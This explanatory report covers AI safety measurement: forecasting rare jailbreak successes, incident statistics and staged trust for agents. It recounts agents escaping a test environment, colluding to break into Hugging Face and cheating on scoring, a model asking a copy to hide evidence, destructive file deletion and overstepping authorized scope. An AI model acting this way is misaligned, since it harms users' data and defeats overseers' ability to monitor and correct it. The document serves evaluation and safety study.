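which is higher for more dangerous queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many distributions and large enough $n$,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use.

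The formula implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the worst query's probability by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. The exponent goes from −4 to −3, so the factor is 0.75. The worst of 10,000 queries should then have an exponent of −2.25, or a probability of about 1 in 180, and the worst of 100,000 should have a probability of about 1 in 50.

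Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for dangerous information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for fitting a bell curve to all the scores. It underestimated the danger in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

In 72% of cases, the prediction was within a factor of ten. If that figure and the average error cover the same predictions, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger tests give more accurate predictions. With 900 queries and a target of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

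Those experiments mostly measured the probability of one specific answer, which can be calculated directly. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the team repeatedly sampled whole replies and counted those containing a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, perhaps partly because the probabilities were larger to begin with.

Many small risks can also add up. If each query has its own probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one failure is

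$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

With a million queries that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this is 63%, even though no single query looks dangerous.

The method assumes that the test queries come from the same population as the real ones, and attackers can break that assumption by changing their approach. Jones and colleagues also extended their forecasts by at most three orders of magnitude, but a developer going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would need to extend them by six. The forecasts are useful for deciding where to look harder, but an error of a factor of 50 is too large when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept.

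Measuring a tiny elicitation probability by repeated sampling also takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correcting for the difference. If the unsafe version gives a certain harmful reply once in 100 attempts and the original gives it once in a million, each such reply from the unsafe version counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. This gives better estimates for a known query, but evaluators still have to find the dangerous queries.

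### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. About 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose evaluations OpenAI and METR had published shortly before.

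On 26 June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same software. OpenAI also shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such conduct, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse conduct.

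OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared on 9 July, two days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. In cybersecurity tests, the model could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. But deployment simulation predicted that, when writing code inside OpenAI, it would take more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Real internal use showed a similar increase. OpenAI had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach severity 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

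These evaluations identified the right kind of misconduct but gave little idea of its possible scale. Not everything that followed reflects a flaw in the evaluations, because the model mainly responsible was not the one they tested.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to a summary by one of them, Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They had already found a way to cheat on the test within hours, but most joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked because they mistakenly assumed it would reject answers obtained by cheating.

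Even people who knew the field well did not expect the agents to cooperate. Cotra, another of the investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for the answers (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026). In the typical cases of cheating known six months earlier, a single agent edited a test or opened an answer file, and extrapolating from those cases would not have predicted the cooperation.

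OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that training had reinforced elaborate cheating and that the agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. OpenAI also missed warning signs. One of its teams had noticed the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't grasp the messages' significance.

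METR's reassurance depended partly on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal systems, but those monitors weren't running on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate with hindsight, and the independent investigators were not asked to examine safeguards.

OpenAI also built a new test after the incident and found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. If that is right, a measured rate of misbehaviour describes a model in a particular setting, and a good record in ChatGPT would be weak evidence of how the same model behaves in a laboratory test with fewer safeguards.

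### Deleted files and a shelved release

After GPT-5.6 came out, users complained that it had deleted their files. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one user who had given the model full access to his computer. Before the release, OpenAI's test for destructive actions had put GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly below GPT-5.5. Its replay of internal coding work gave a clearer warning by predicting more severe overreach, which includes deleting data without permission. In one internal case, a user asked the model to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

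OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company shelved the release after internal tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the scope it was authorized to act in.

This is how a pre-release measure is supposed to work, but it leaves no way to check the measure. Because customers never used the model, nobody can count how often it would have overstepped in deployment. Employers likewise can't observe how the applicants they reject would have performed. If OpenAI retrains the model and releases it later, the deployment record will be for a different system.

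### Why single cases give no error rate

An error rate for safety tests would be the share of systems that pass and then cause serious harm. The intrusion adds at most one such case, and it's unclear whether it counts, because the published tests covered a different model and found warning signs.

The number of systems that passed is just as uncertain. One failure among five such systems would be a rate of 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%. One among 200 would be a rate of 0.5%. The systems would also have to be comparable, but tests, models and safeguards all change between releases.

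People hear about incidents when something goes badly wrong and somebody notices. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, draws on press reports. Such a database can show that a kind of harm is possible but not how often it happens, because journalists don't report on coding sessions in which no files are lost.

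The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents and wants companies to log incidents systematically. Complete logs would give a better count of incidents, but to calculate a rate, companies would also have to publish how many times their agents ran, under what safeguards, and what share of runs anyone checked. Random samples such as OpenAI's replayed conversations avoid this problem for common faults because they also include harmless replies.

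### Activity as a proxy for value

Records of use also measure capability, but companies usually count what is easy to count. He et al. found that the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, was 2.09 times its baseline. Productivity would have roughly doubled if each pull request were worth as much as before, but an AI tool can make small or poor changes easier to propose, much as ChatGPT made job applications easier to write.

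Measured gains from AI tend to be smaller when the measure is closer to the user. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that even the 180% increase came with only 30% more software releases and no corresponding rise in downloads.

Releases and downloads are imperfect measures too. The extra activity may go toward making existing software more reliable, and new projects take time to reach a release. Downloads depend on how much software people want, so the total might stay flat even if each program improved. Still, the gap between activity and these two measures is too large to treat activity as a measure of value.

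Similarly, Anthropic (2026), in *When AI builds itself*, says that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of research. The two findings are compatible. Suppose writing code takes a share $f$ of a researcher's time, and AI removes a share $s$ of that work without adding any elsewhere. Research then speeds up by a factor of

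$$\frac{1}{1 - fs}.$$

If $f$ is 40% and $s$ is 80%, the factor is about 1.5. A doubling would require researchers to have spent at least 62.5% of their time writing code. The true gain is probably smaller, because someone has to review the code, and Claude's share of the lines may not match its share of the effort if it writes the easy lines or lines that nobody would otherwise have written.

To measure how much AI speeds up its researchers, a company could pick a few research projects in advance, decide what would count as finishing them, and randomly assign which teams may use AI. The researchers' own estimates wouldn't be enough, since the developers in METR's trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

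### Building a track record

The most direct evidence about an agent comes from letting it do the job, because this measures the target itself instead of a proxy. To limit the damage from mistakes, the support firm could first have a person approve the agent's replies, then let it issue refunds of up to $20, then up to $200, extending its authority only after a clean record at each stage.

Suppose the agent handles $n$ tickets without a serious failure. If failures are independent and equally likely on each ticket, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. If a failure costs $H$ and the firm will accept an expected loss of at most $L$ per ticket, it needs a clean record of about

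$$n = \frac{3H}{L}$$

tickets. At an acceptable loss of 10 cents, a mistake worth $20 requires 600 clean tickets, and one worth $200 requires 6,000. If the agent could wipe records worth $100,000, the firm would need 3 million. At 50,000 tickets a month, that would take five years.

By then the vendor will have replaced the agent several times, and the firm can't simply pool the records of successive agents. In OpenAI's data, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and extremist content became about five times as common. The old record was still a reasonable first guess at the new model's rates, but it would be a poor basis for promising that something almost never happens.

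When a new version arrives, the firm should give the agent less authority at first, even if the vendor calls the update minor. It could replay old tickets with the new version and compare the results before restoring that authority. It should do the same when it changes the agent's instructions or tools, because OpenAI found that these can matter a lot.

Even a long clean record on small refunds is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when more is at stake. METR also warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to hide it, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule this out. The firm should therefore keep auditing random tickets at every stage, even when nothing seems wrong.

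Reducing the harm from the most expensive mistakes is often easier than proving that the agent won't make them. If hourly backups cut the cost of a wiped record from $100,000 to $200, the number of tickets the agent must handle without a wipe falls from 3 million to 6,000, which the firm can collect in less than four days. The agent must not have access to the backups.
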